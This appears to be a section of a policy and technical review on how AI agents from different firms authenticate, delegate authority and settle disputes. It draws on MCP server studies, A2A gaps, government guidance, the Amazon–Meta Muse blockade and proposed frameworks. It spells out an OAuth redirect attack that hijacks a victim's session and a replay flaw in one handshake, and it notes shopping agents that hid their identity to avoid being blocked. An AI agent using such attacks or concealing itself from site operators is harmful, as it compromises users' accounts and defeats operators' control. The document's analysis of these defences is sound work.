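A specification protects people only if developers follow it. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find possible MCP servers. They contacted 28,715 of these and confirmed that 7,973 were MCP servers. About 41 percent of the confirmed servers required no login, 30 percent used OAuth, and 29 percent used a fixed token or API key.

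The first figure probably overstates the risk, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who connected could read more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The search missed servers behind firewalls, so we can infer little from it about private connections between business partners.

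They then tested the OAuth logins of 119 servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The most common flaw involved automatic registration, which lets a program introduce itself to a server it has never contacted. The program also tells the server where to send the one-time code that follows a successful login. On 114 of the 119 servers, it could give any address it liked, which makes this attack possible:

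1. The attacker registers a program and gives his own address for the codes.
2. He sends the victim a link to the server's genuine login page.
3. The victim logs in and approves the request.
4. The server sends the code to the attacker, who trades it for a token and takes over the victim's session.

A careful victim might notice the strange address, but the consent pages on 72 servers didn't display it. Nine of the confirmed vulnerabilities now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

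Zhou and colleagues found a flaw in every server they tested, but they tested only MCP servers that allowed automatic registration and let the team complete a login. They had to exclude 316 behind strict company access controls, which may be better protected. Automatic registration is meant to let unknown programs supply their own addresses, so this flaw is partly a risk of the method itself. Ordinary websites have similar problems. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth login services left at least one known threat unaddressed. The evidence for widespread poor practice is strong, but it's less clear that agents' servers are much worse than others.

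Of the 119 servers, 81 also logged in to another company's service on the user's behalf, somewhat as B passes the booking to C. About 18 servers mishandled this second login. Twelve, for example, protected the first login but not the second with PKCE, a safeguard that ties the one-time code to the program that started the login. Each company's part could look sound on its own while the connection between them was weak. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether A2A servers have the same flaws.

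### What A2A leaves to the people who use it

A, B and C would use A2A to talk to each other, so its omissions matter more for the Lisbon booking than the frameworks' omissions do. Version 1.0 does include some protections. According to AGNTCY, a card can list different permissions for different skills, so C could demand more from a caller charging a room than from one asking for a price. Optional extensions to the protocol must not let anyone bypass an agent's main security controls. Ghumare adds that a server should give the same answer whether a task doesn't exist or the caller isn't allowed to see it, so that strangers can't discover other customers' tasks by guessing.

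But A2A 1.0 leaves these matters to whoever builds or runs the agents:

- Getting credentials. Red Hat (2025) explained, for an earlier version, that an agent must get its credentials through a process outside the protocol, and *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* describes the same arrangement for 1.0.
- Authorization rules. As SecureW2's *A2A Protocol Security* notes, the protocol doesn't define who may use which skill or read which data.
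- Trust in signatures. Each operator keeps its own list of acceptable keys and decides what happens when a check fails.
- Finding agents. There is no standard registry, so a firm has to build or buy a directory.
- The meaning of skills. A card describes a skill with a name, tags and examples, so B must use a model or its own rules to decide whether C's "accommodation" skill covers a serviced apartment.
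- Separating customers. A server that works for several customers can label their requests, but A2A defines no format for the label.
- Payment, for which the parties need another protocol.

Leaving authorization rules to each firm is sensible, for the same reason as with approvals. The lack of a way to get credentials is a bigger problem between firms that have no existing relationship. If B's agent finds C in a directory, it can read on C's card that C requires an OAuth token, but the two firms have to arrange the token separately, and an agent that needs C immediately can't wait for a contract. Some servers could use automatic registration, but it carries the risks that Zhou and colleagues found.

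Ghumare also reports that builders complain about tracing. A request may go from one agent to another over A2A and then to a database through MCP, and each layer keeps its own records. A2A gives every task an identifier, which helps reconstruct the A2A part of the route.

### Official advice

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Its recommendations, published in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), largely match the eight requirements. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, connect to other agents over mutual TLS, and give fresh proof of identity before every privileged call. A central component should decide on each request, and credentials should expire when the job is done.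 If an agent passes on authority without explicit approval, the grant should have an expiry time and the system should record the delegation chain.

The agencies go further in some respects. They want agents to prove that they are running unmodified code, and they recommend reputation scores that fall when an agent behaves strangely. They don't say how to calculate the scores or prevent fake reports.

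The guidance also goes too far in saying that mutual TLS ensures non-repudiation, which means that a sender can't later deny what it sent. Mutual TLS lets B confirm who is at the other end of a connection, but both ends share the keys that protect the messages, so B could have written any message in its own records. To prove to a court that A asked for the room, B needs a message that A signed. The guidance does recommend signed commands, which would solve the problem.

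Most of the advice suits an organisation securing its own agents. For example, it recommends keeping a registry of trusted agents, denying access to any agent not on it, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running. A can do this for its own agents, but it can't check which agents C is running. The guidance also tells organisations to accept outside components only from trusted sources and to keep a list of approved ones. B could follow this by refusing to work with C, which it found a minute ago. That would be safe, but A wouldn't get a room.

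The agencies describe the relevant standards as immature and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Booking a refundable 90-euro room might qualify, but sending a traveller's passport details to an unfamiliar firm probably wouldn't.

The Australian Signals Directorate's list of resources also includes the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a catalogue of risks that OWASP, a community project on software security, released in December 2025. B's developers could use it to decide which attacks to test, but B and C would still have to agree on their own credentials and rules. The agencies warn that OWASP's separate list for language models may miss threats specific to agents.

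### One firm and three

The table compares what a firm can use today for its own agents with what A, B and C could use between them.

| Need | Inside one firm | Between separate firms |
|---|---|---|
| Find an agent | the firm's own list | private directories and competing registries, with no standard one |
| Know which agent is calling | SPIFFE certificates, already in use at large companies | works after the firms exchange issuers' keys; A2A does not supply credentials |
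| Know who authorized it | company login and token exchange | drafts for firms that share a login provider; no adopted standard for a longer chain |
| Narrow authority at each step | a broker, macaroons or Biscuit | Biscuit tokens are technically suitable, but the firms must agree on what the conditions mean |
| Make stolen tokens useless | mutual TLS or DPoP | the same methods, though A2A also permits plain API keys |
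| Check each action outside the model | available as an addition, but missing from the audited frameworks' defaults | each firm can enforce its own rules, but may not be able to read another firm's limits |
| Withdraw authority | one administrator can cancel tokens and stop agents | a standard format for notices exists, but firms must connect their systems beforehand |
| Reconstruct what happened | the firm can collect all its logs | each firm holds part of the record |
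| Judge future conduct | the firm's own tests and experience | certificates with limited meaning and scores that are cheap to manipulate |
| Catch a bad choice within the limits | spending rules and human review | the same, with less information about why the other agent made its choice |

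## Why has no complete framework emerged?

A firm can protect its own agents fairly well with existing software, but A, B and C would have to work out many of the same protections among themselves. People who work on the problem give several reasons for this gap, which lead to different predictions. If the only problem is that agents are too new, the gap should close as standards mature. If some companies gain by keeping other companies' agents out, it could stay open even after the standards are finished.

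### A young technology

Perhaps nobody has had enough time to build a complete framework. Google announced A2A only in April 2025. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which shows organisations how to apply security standards, published its concept paper on identity for agents on 5 February 2026, with comments due by 2 April. Ryan Galluzzo, a co-author, later told a conference that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when NIST starts this kind of work, according to Biometric Update.

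The centre received about 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments, and has since released a summary on an online resource hub. The concept paper left consumers' agents for later, but Galluzzo said the centre will now look at them as well as at agents inside enterprises.

NCCoE's project is still at an early stage. Its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for super intelligence and replaces the concept paper's "AI".) The centre has replaced the fixed comment period with a rolling review and, according to the page, has not yet decided whether a demonstration or some other output would help most.

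Much of the relevant work, including the grant for firms that share a login provider and the proposals for recording chains of delegation, is still in draft because the technology is new. But its newness doesn't explain the parts of the problem that predate AI agents, such as agreeing on what each permission means, which PolicyMaker left to the parties in 1996.

Identity systems for humans have had much longer to mature. Biometric Update reports that they still work poorly across borders after years of effort, according to Debora Comparin, who co-chairs a new group on agent identity at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN telecommunications agency. Company logins have done better, but mostly between firms that had already agreed to work together, so time seems to help when the parties know each other and want to connect.

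### Who writes which standard

No single organisation is responsible for the whole problem. The table shows the main groups and what each contributes.

| Group | Work relevant to agents | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| IETF, OAuth group | tokens that grant access, and ways to pass authority on | older standards in wide use, newer ones in draft |
| IETF, WIMSE group | identities for software whose requests cross several systems | drafts |
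| IETF, Web Bot Auth group | cryptographic proof of which automated program is visiting a website | in progress |
| IETF, AUDIT session | tracing delegation and interactions between agents | exploratory meeting in November 2026 |
| W3C, which sets web standards | decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials | published standards |
| OpenID Foundation | login statements, security notices between firms, and a common way to ask an outside component for a decision | published standards, with proposed extensions for agents |
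| FIDO Alliance | passkeys, the AP2 payment protocol, and credentials that bind an agent to its user | passkeys in wide use, agent work early |
| ITU focus group | identity, delegated authority and accountability for agents | reports that other bodies may turn into standards |
| China's national standard | a unified system for identifying and connecting agents, in seven parts | announced |

Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication of work than one might expect. For example, one IETF group is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content. It does not try to identify the programs that visit a site, which Web Bot Auth is working on, or check whether they comply. However, Flanagan compared only the W3C and the IETF, and she doesn't claim to map the whole field. Work elsewhere overlaps more, for instance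 among the competing registries and among the drafts on recording delegation.

The larger difficulty may be the missing links between standards, such as the one between SPIFFE certificates and A2A Agent Cards. A firm that uses both has to devise its own link, and its partner may devise a different one.

The ITU's focus group comes closest to covering the whole subject. It started on 9 July 2026 with the support of 54 governments, and has drawn more than 400 participants, including 48 companies. Comparin says its purpose is to avoid the fragmentation that happened with human identity. But the group can't issue binding standards. It passes its reports to the ITU's security study group or to other bodies, and has meetings planned until at least May 2027. The security study group has increased its work items on agents from eight to 25 in a year.

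China's approach is more centralised. Biometric Update's *'Age of agentics' prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes a plan for one identity framework covering all AI agents, which would let companies plug in standardised parts. This could unify the separate systems within China, but a Chinese agent would still need a way to deal with businesses abroad, such as a hotel in Lisbon.

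The web got secure connections even though several groups divided the work. The ITU wrote the format for website certificates, the IETF wrote the encryption protocol, and browser makers decided which certificate authorities to accept. This worked partly because browser makers could show a warning on any site that didn't comply, which site owners couldn't accept. No company has comparable power over agents that talk to each other through A2A. The division of work therefore explains why the pieces don't fit together, but not why nobody has had a strong enough reason to fix that.

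### Extend or replace?

Specialists also disagree about whether to build on existing identity standards. Galluzzo says the community is divided between an evolutionary and a revolutionary approach and that the evolutionary camp is larger, but he gives no figures. The concept paper also asked how to apply existing standards to agents, which may have attracted people who already favoured doing so.

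Fisher and Galluzzo argue in NIST's August post for extending existing standards. Most of the failures they see are old ones with known remedies, such as shared passwords, permanent keys and overly broad access. For example, an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request permission as specific as booking one hotel room for up to 900 euros. Transaction Tokens, still in development, carry the context of a request along a chain of calls so that authority can narrow on the way, though mainly within one trust domain. Fisher and Galluzzo accept that these standards must evolve, but argue that developers who ignore them will repeat mistakes that took decades to fix.

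Others reach similar conclusions. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a separate NIST request about agent security and finds a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the foundation but are incomplete for agents. Some respondents, such as the login company Okta, sell products built on today's standards and would gain from extending them. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argues that OAuth has already shown that limited, revocable delegation can work across the internet.

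Those who want to replace existing systems argue that agents are a new kind of actor. Aegis Labs (2026) told the NCCoE that these systems were designed for humans and service accounts (logins for programs) and do not extend cleanly to agents. It wants a third category with its own authorization model, and has written a specification for one.

A commenter on NIST's post, from the company Hushmesh, argued more specifically that dependencies accumulate with every firm in a chain. When B accepts a certificate from A, it also relies on A's administrators, key storage and infrastructure. When C accepts a request that came through B, it relies on A's and B's arrangements and can inspect neither. Hushmesh proposes new cryptographic identifiers that would link an agent to everything it depends on, so that others could verify those dependencies. Like Aegis Labs, it has been developing its own alternative.

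Hushmesh is right that the dependencies add up, but a new identifier could at most make them visible. B would still have to trust someone's assurance that A's administrators guard their keys carefully. Another commenter correctly objected that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does there, as the example of the attacker's hotel at 590 euros showed. Any new identity system would have the same limitation.

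This disagreement is a weak explanation for the missing framework. The two camps want many of the same things, including a separate identity for each agent and authority that someone can limit and withdraw. The larger camp could finish its own standards while the smaller one experiments, but it hasn't.

### Amazon blocks Muse

A dispute between Amazon and Meta in September 2026 showed that companies may not want their agents to work together. All three explanations assume that they do.

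Meta released Muse, a personal agent, in the United States on 8 September. Muse can browse websites, send emails and shop with a single-use card number. Meta also connected it directly to some services, including Gmail, Ticketmaster and Shopify, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. Meta had no such arrangement with Amazon, so Muse used Amazon's website much as a person would.

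Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking the agent on the night of Sunday 20 September. Bishop (2026) first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Customers who tried to shop through Muse saw pop-ups stating that it was an unauthorized agent and violated Amazon's conditions of use.

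Amazon blocked Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site, saying that such applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate" (The Business Times, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site*, 2026). A spokesperson added that food delivery apps and online travel agencies normally ask businesses to opt in. Amazon also complained that Meta had never asked for permission, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon's terms require agents to include a short identifying text in their requests, and Muse sent none. Amazon called the agent an "undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts" (SC Media, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*).

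Meta had addressed some of these concerns when it launched Muse. In its announcement, quoted in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, Meta said that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Meta also claims that Muse asks the user before sensitive actions and that a monitoring agent called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends online. These measures protect the customer from some mistakes by Muse, but they don't answer Amazon's objection that it never agreed to deal with Muse.

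Amazon's own shopping agent, Buy for Me, buys from other companies' sites. Amazon says the agent identifies itself and that brands can opt out. This is more open than Muse's behaviour on Amazon, but opt-out is a weaker rule than the opt-in that Amazon describes as standard practice for its own store.

By late November the two companies were negotiating. Two of the main issues are search results and advertising, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026). Amazon's advertising business brings in $68.6 billion, and an agent that goes straight to a product could bypass the advertisements. Amazon's executives also worry that shopping agents will weaken its relationship with customers. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". The companies declined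 to comment on the talks, so this account depends on unnamed sources.

### Would a shared protocol have let Muse in?

According to an opinion article in *Infosecurity Magazine*, the companies in the dispute fell back on terms of service and pop-ups because there was no agreed protocol for agents to identify themselves. The article compares Amazon's identifying text to someone stating their name at an unmonitored door, since any program can copy the text.

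A shared protocol would address some of Amazon's concerns much better than others:

| Amazon's concern | What a protocol could change |
|---|---|
| Muse does not identify itself | Muse could sign its requests, and Amazon could verify the signature |
| Meta stores customers' login details | Amazon could issue Muse a limited token, so Muse would not need the password |
| Muse can open order histories | the token could exclude them |
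| Muse may present products badly | an official connection could supply accurate data, but Meta would still decide what to show |
| shoppers do not see Amazon's advertisements | nothing, unless the companies agree on terms |
| Meta comes between Amazon and its customers | nothing, unless the companies agree on terms |

Amazon had already recognised Muse well enough to block it, and a signature on every request would have made blocking more reliable. This gives the operator of an unwelcome agent a reason to stay anonymous. Amazon's earlier dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent, was similar. The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* reports that Perplexity chose not to send text that would have told Amazon an agent was active and let it block the agent. The technology for this simple form of identification had existed for decades.

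A shared protocol probably would not have resolved the dispute, because the companies disagreed about whether Muse should have access and on what terms. It would still make a deal easier to carry out. The *Infosecurity Magazine* article argues that without a shared protocol, every developer must build a separate connection for every platform. Meta can afford this. Jolyen (2026), in *Amazon and Meta Reportedly Discuss Muse AI Shopping Integration*, mentions partnerships with Walmart and the grocery service Instacart. A small travel agency can't negotiate with every hotel chain in the same way, so it would gain much more from a common protocol than the companies with the most power to establish one.

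Regulators could also force a platform to admit other companies' agents. The European Commission (2026) has taken interim measures so that rival AI assistants keep free access to Meta's WhatsApp while the Commission investigates. An order like this can settle whether a platform must admit outside agents, but the platform would still need a reliable way to tell which agent is connecting.

The dispute is imperfect evidence about the Lisbon booking because Muse was using a website made for people, whereas A, B and C run agents meant to talk to each other. All three firms also want the booking to succeed, so conflicting interests can't explain why they lack a standard way to narrow and withdraw authority. But interests seem to affect which parts get built. Payments are among the most developed areas, with detailed designs from Google and Mastercard, and a card company earns more when more purchases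 go through.

### Who pays for the wrong room?

If A's agent ignores its limit and books a room for 1,100 euros, A could blame the company that supplied the agent, B for accepting the request without checking the grant, or C for charging the card. Flanagan asks who is responsible in a similar case, where a trip exceeds its budget. Many jurisdictions have no clear legal answer.

The most prominent ruling so far is about access to a website, not payment. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. A district judge granted an injunction in March 2026. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction and sent the case back.

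The decision depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to click, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. It called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", according to Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026).

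That reasoning may not protect Meta. Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud and uses a browser there, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), so the computers contacting Amazon are Meta's. The court limited its decision to the facts before it, and Amazon can still bring claims for breach of contract. The ruling may also shift some of the risk to users, because if the user is the one accessing the site, the user may be the one breaking its rules, as the headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) points out. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* notes that the judges read the statute narrowly partly because a broader reading could expose individual users to criminal liability.

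Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, told the same conference as Galluzzo that US protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. Those rules protect a cardholder from charges by someone who had no authority to use the card. They are better suited to theft than to the case of A's agent, which had permission to book a hotel but spent too much. Courts have developed a large body of law about people who exceed their authority, but they developed it for human representatives such as estate agents.

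Unclear liability can delay a framework because nobody knows who should pay for security. Payment cards are a useful comparison. Shikiar points out that US card companies kept the insecure magnetic stripe for years after other countries had adopted chips. In October 2015 the card networks changed their rules so that a shop without a chip reader generally had to bear the losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops a direct financial reason to replace their equipment.

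The card networks made that change through their own contracts, without waiting for a new law. A, B and C could also sign a contract that makes B pay whenever it accepts a request above A's limit. Unsettled law therefore better explains the lack of a framework between strangers, as when B has just found C in a directory, than between firms that already have contracts. The American Arbitration Association is promoting a protocol through which agents could discover each other's legal terms and agree on how to resolve disputes, which might help strangers if courts enforce such agreements.

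### Is adoption all that is missing?

Some people think the problem is easier than the search for causes makes it sound. According to the *Infosecurity Magazine* article, "none of this requires a fundamental research breakthrough", and the missing pieces are adoption and practical experience. A company can already give each agent its own identity, check its actions at a gateway, require a person's approval for serious ones, and keep a secure log. Shikiar similarly writes that the gap is in trust, not technical capability.

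Good evidence supports this view. Existing standards already cover most of the requirements in *Delegation Without Trust*, and many known failures come from developers who did not use available protections. Muse and Comet, for example, did not send a line of text.

But some of what A, B and C need isn't available to adopt, including a reliable way to stop C's agent after A withdraws B's grant, and a shared definition of "a hotel". To close these gaps, somebody has to write a specification and persuade others to use it, though this may not require new science.

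The adoption view also doesn't explain why companies haven't adopted the parts that exist. Inside one firm, developers may be in a hurry, in which case easier tools would help. Perplexity had a different reason, since identifying its agent would have let Amazon block it.

### Which causes matter most

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes, so any ranking is a judgement. Conflicting incentives and unsettled liability probably matter most for a framework meant to cover strangers and competitors. More time will not necessarily remove them. Even with a finished standard, Amazon could still refuse Muse, and a hotel would still be unsure whom to sue. The two causes also reinforce each other, because a company that can't tell what another firm's agent might cost it has one more reason to keep that agent out.

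Between firms that want to cooperate, the newness of the technology matters more. A, B and C could settle liability by contract, but they would still have to wait for drafts to become standards and for someone to specify how the standards fit together. The division of work among standards bodies slows this down. The disagreement over whether to extend or replace existing standards seems to matter least.

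The talks between Amazon and Meta may test part of this judgement. If Muse is shopping on Amazon a few weeks after the companies agree on advertising and search results, missing standards were not the main obstacle between them. If they agree on the financial terms but then spend a year working out how Amazon can verify what each customer allowed, this ranking underrates the technical problems.

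## What would a workable design need?

Suppose A, B and C have agreed on commercial terms and now want one system for their agents that covers everything from finding a partner to resolving a dispute. They could build on frameworks that several groups have already proposed, which cover most of the problem.

### Five proposed frameworks

Five of these proposals would give each agent a cryptographic identity and let other firms check what it is allowed to do. They differ mainly in where the checks happen and who controls them.

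King and colleagues put the checks at the border between firms. Each trust domain has an authority that sets policy, an issuer of credentials, and a gateway that handles traffic with other domains. When firm A's agent sends a request to firm B's, a gateway checks it, exchanges the agent's token for one that works at B, and passes on a record of the task. Gateways can also translate between protocols, so A and B needn't use the same one.

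*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) puts the checks in front of each service. Every agent carries a signed "passport" with its key, issuer, principal and a trust level from L0 to L4. The Trust Gate checks the passport, the trust level, the service's policy, the context (such as a spending limit) and any revocation, and refuses the request if any check fails.

Huang and colleagues add two services to their decentralised identifiers and credentials. A naming service would let B's agent search for a skill, such as hotel booking, without knowing C's name. A session authority would track every agent's open connections, and plug-ins at each service would apply its decisions.

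*BlockA2A* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines decentralised identifiers with a blockchain. Programs on the blockchain, called smart contracts, control access, and the blockchain stores fingerprints of what the agents did.

A year later the same researchers, with two others, dropped the blockchain. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *InterSAGE* that transaction delays, fees and the need for a shared ledger had limited where BlockA2A could run. In InterSAGE, a Global Agent Registry instead signs an identity card for each agent. The card identifies the agent's developer, code, operator and deployment, and sets an upper limit on what the agent may ever do. A separate component called the kernel holds the agent's private key, so a hijacked model can request signatures but can't copy the key.

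None of these is an adopted standard. BlockA2A and InterSAGE are research proposals, as is the framework by Huang and colleagues. The other two are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which lapse after six months unless renewed. The March 2026 draft by King and colleagues expired on 16 September, while Sharif's August draft runs until 27 February 2027. Both drafts set out requirements but don't define a protocol that two programmers could implement separately and expect their implementations to work together.

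| Design | Whom participants must trust | How authority ends | What the authors built or measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | each firm's policy authority and gateway | gateways and services check the credential's status | requirements and example flows only |
| Sharif | the issuers that each service accepts | status checks, with notices for urgent cases | a survey of MCP servers, not a test of the design |
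| Huang and colleagues | credential issuers and the session authority | the authority ends all the agent's sessions | a demonstration kit for agent identities |
| BlockA2A | the ledger and the code of its contracts | a contract withdraws permission | an A2A version, tested against several kinds of attack |
| InterSAGE | the registry and each agent's kernel | the registry cancels a card and all cards derived from it | no tests yet; proofs and measurements are to follow |

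### Where the designs fall short for three firms

The registry in InterSAGE is a single point of failure. Zou and colleagues assume that it is honest and that nobody steals its main key, and they acknowledge that a theft would be catastrophic. Several registries could share the work, but the paper leaves to future work how one registry would recognise another's cards, which is much the same problem that A, B and C have now.

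Sharif avoids this by letting each service choose which issuers to accept, but this makes his trust levels confusing. An agent reaches L2 only if the service it contacts already accepts its issuer. However, the issuer writes the level into the passport in advance, when it can't know which services will accept it as an issuer, so C would have to work out the level itself.

The designs also handle revocation better inside a firm than between firms. When InterSAGE cancels an agent's card, it also cancels the cards of all its sub-agents, but a sub-agent must belong to the same tenant (roughly, the same customer organisation) as its parent. Cancelling B's card would stop B's price-comparing helpers but leave C's card valid. Zou and colleagues also suggest storing copies of cards locally to avoid repeated lookups, so a cancellation that takes effect immediately at the registry may reach C later.

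The session authority proposed by Huang and colleagues could reach C if C installed a plug-in that carried out its commands. Whoever ran that authority could see which agents were connected and disconnect any of them. A travel agency might reasonably refuse to give a customer or a competitor that power.

Sharif requires services to be able to verify a passport offline, and he lets them skip revocation checks for low-trust operations. His example passport lasts three months, and a thief with its key could keep using it at a service that skips these checks until the passport expires. King and colleagues instead recommend credentials that last hours or days.

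BlockA2A has the most experimental support, though the results come from its own developers. Zou and colleagues report that it resisted several kinds of attack and that most critical security operations took less than a second, which is fast enough for booking a hotel.

Sharif's main measurement concerns the need for his design. He surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers in April 2026 and reports that 99.4 percent had no cryptographic identity verification, message signing or replay protection. Servers without these protections could still require a login, and most of the servers that Zhou and colleagues confirmed did require one.

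InterSAGE shows why a design needs outside review before firms rely on it. When agents A and B identify each other, each agent's kernel signs and sends a random number that it chose itself. B's kernel should instead sign the number that A just sent, which would prove that B was answering now. As Zou and colleagues describe the exchange, an attacker could record B's reply to another customer and replay it to A. The two sides also compute a "shared secret" from the numbers and signatures they exchanged, so anyone who saw the messages could compute it too. Running the exchange inside mutual TLS would prevent both attacks.

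InterSAGE also limits what two agents may do together to

*S*(session) = *S*(policy) ∩ *S*(A) ∩ *S*(B),

where *S*(A) and *S*(B) are the most that each agent may ever do and *S*(policy) is what B allows A. Suppose A's agent may request rooms and pay for them, while B's may request rooms and search hotel databases. Only requesting rooms is in both sets, so B's agent couldn't search the databases for A, although that is why A hired it. A would have to give its own agent a permission that it doesn't need. The rule suits a manager and an assistant better than two firms with different skills.

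### Three ways to anchor trust

Whichever design they choose, A, B and C need some basis for accepting each other's keys. They could sign agreements in pairs, join a federation with common rules, or register on a public ledger.

Pairwise agreements work well for a few partners. If *n* firms all want to deal with each other, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, which is 3 for three firms and 4,950 for a hundred. A federation of a hundred firms needs only a hundred applications to join, but somebody has to run the federation.

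| | Agreements in pairs | Federation | Public ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | low for one partner, but each new partner adds more | one application, probably with a fee and an audit | very low to register, plus a fee for each entry |
| Speed | slow to negotiate, then fast | fast between members | fast to register, but each change waits for the ledger |
| Privacy | only the two firms need to know | the managers know the members, and may learn who deals with whom | outsiders may trace relationships, and old entries stay |
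| Concentration of power | the larger partner can dictate terms | the managers can exclude a firm | no single gatekeeper, but popular issuers and the ledger's developers gain influence |

A ledger gives everyone the same record of who registered which key, but it can't establish who deserves trust. Registering on the ERC-8004 registries was cheap, which led to many registrations without a working service. Huang and colleagues list the difficulty of establishing initial trust among the drawbacks of decentralised systems, along with cost, governance and the permanence of data.

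A federation of travel firms seems the best basis for the Lisbon booking. It would let B and C deal with each other within a minute of meeting, and both would have something to lose by breaking the rules. A could keep its existing contract with B. Firms that exchange very sensitive data could also sign separate agreements with each other, and a ledger could store fingerprints of records without being used to control who may trade.

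### The Lisbon booking in a combined design

Suppose B, C and A's payment provider belong to such a federation. The booking could then go as follows:

1. B's agent searches the federation's directory. Ordinary software discards any Agent Card that a member hasn't signed.
2. B's and C's gateways connect over mutual TLS with short-lived certificates. Each checks that the other's issuer is a member and is vouching only for its own firm.
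3. B's agent presents A's grant for up to 900 euros and its own narrower grant for up to 600 at one hotel. The narrower grant works only for the key of C's agent.
4. C's gateway checks the booking against C's rules. A's payment provider checks it against both grants and sets aside 590 euros, so no other agent can spend the same money.
5. C signs a receipt for the reservation. B countersigns it, and the payment provider sends A a copy.
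6. At 17:33 A learns that an attacker controls B's agent and cancels B's grant. The payment provider refuses to release the 590 euros and notifies C.
7. The hotel demands a cancellation fee. A, B and C submit their receipts to an arbitrator whom their terms already name.

In this design, C doesn't have to judge whether A is honest or solvent, because A's payment provider knows A and promises to pay if the charge meets the conditions. A also finds out about C without relying on B, because C sends its payment request to that provider.

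Setting the money aside before paying it, as hotels already do with card deposits, leaves time to cancel. But C may already have committed to the hotel, relying on the provider's promise. The rules must therefore state when the promise becomes final and who pays for a cancellation before then. No sensible hotel would accept an arrangement that A could always cancel for free.

| Step | What exists | What needs an agreed profile | What remains unsolved |
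|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | signed cards, private directories | common names for skills, rules for listing members | predicting how well an unfamiliar agent will work |
| Mutual authentication | mutual TLS, SPIFFE certificates | a link between the certificate and the Agent Card | reliable notice that another firm has changed its model |
| Proof of authority | signed grants that each holder can narrow | the meaning of conditions, such as whether a price includes tax | turning a vague request into limits that match what the person meant |
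| Check outside the model | gateways, payment limits, shared counters | a way for C's gateway to read B's conditions | spotting a bad choice within the limits |
| Signed receipt | digital signatures, linked logs | the fields in the receipt and who signs them | proving that the room matched its description |
| Withdrawal | status checks, security notices | confirmation that every gateway enforces the withdrawal | stopping work at a firm that nobody can reach |
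| Dispute | contracts, arbitration, reversed card charges | terms that software can identify | assigning blame when a deceived agent stayed within its limits |

The agreed profiles mostly require negotiation. A travel association could decide that "price" always includes city tax, much as airlines agreed on three-letter airport codes. Agreeing on such terms for hotels alone would be far easier than defining permissions for every industry, so a workable framework may need a small common core and a separate vocabulary for each trade.

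### Receipts that both sides can check

If each firm keeps only its own log, each can change its story after a dispute begins. Sharif proposes a chain of records to make changes visible. For each action, the software computes a hash of the request and another of the response, and combines them into

*b* = Hash(Hash(request) ∥ Hash(response)),

where ∥ means joining two texts. Each new record also contains a hash from the previous record. If someone later alters the earlier request, the hashes no longer match.

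Sharif's draft describes this link in two ways. In one place, the next record contains only *b*, and in another it contains a hash of the whole previous record. With only *b*, C could change the recorded time from 17:34 to 17:31 without breaking the chain, because *b* doesn't cover the time. A hash of the whole record would reveal the change. Also, if B's developers chose one version and C's chose the other, each side's software would reject the other's genuine logs.

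Even a correct chain doesn't stop C from rewriting its entire log, so Sharif recommends regularly sending the latest hash to an outside witness. The ledger in BlockA2A does this with Merkle proofs. The software hashes records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, which it publishes. C can later prove that a receipt was among 1,024 records by showing the receipt and ten hashes, without revealing the other records.

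A witness can't detect an event that C never recorded. Signed receipts for both parties address this, because C can't hide a booking if B holds C's signature. Either firm could still refuse to sign after receiving what it wanted, so the payment provider should release the money only once it has both signatures.

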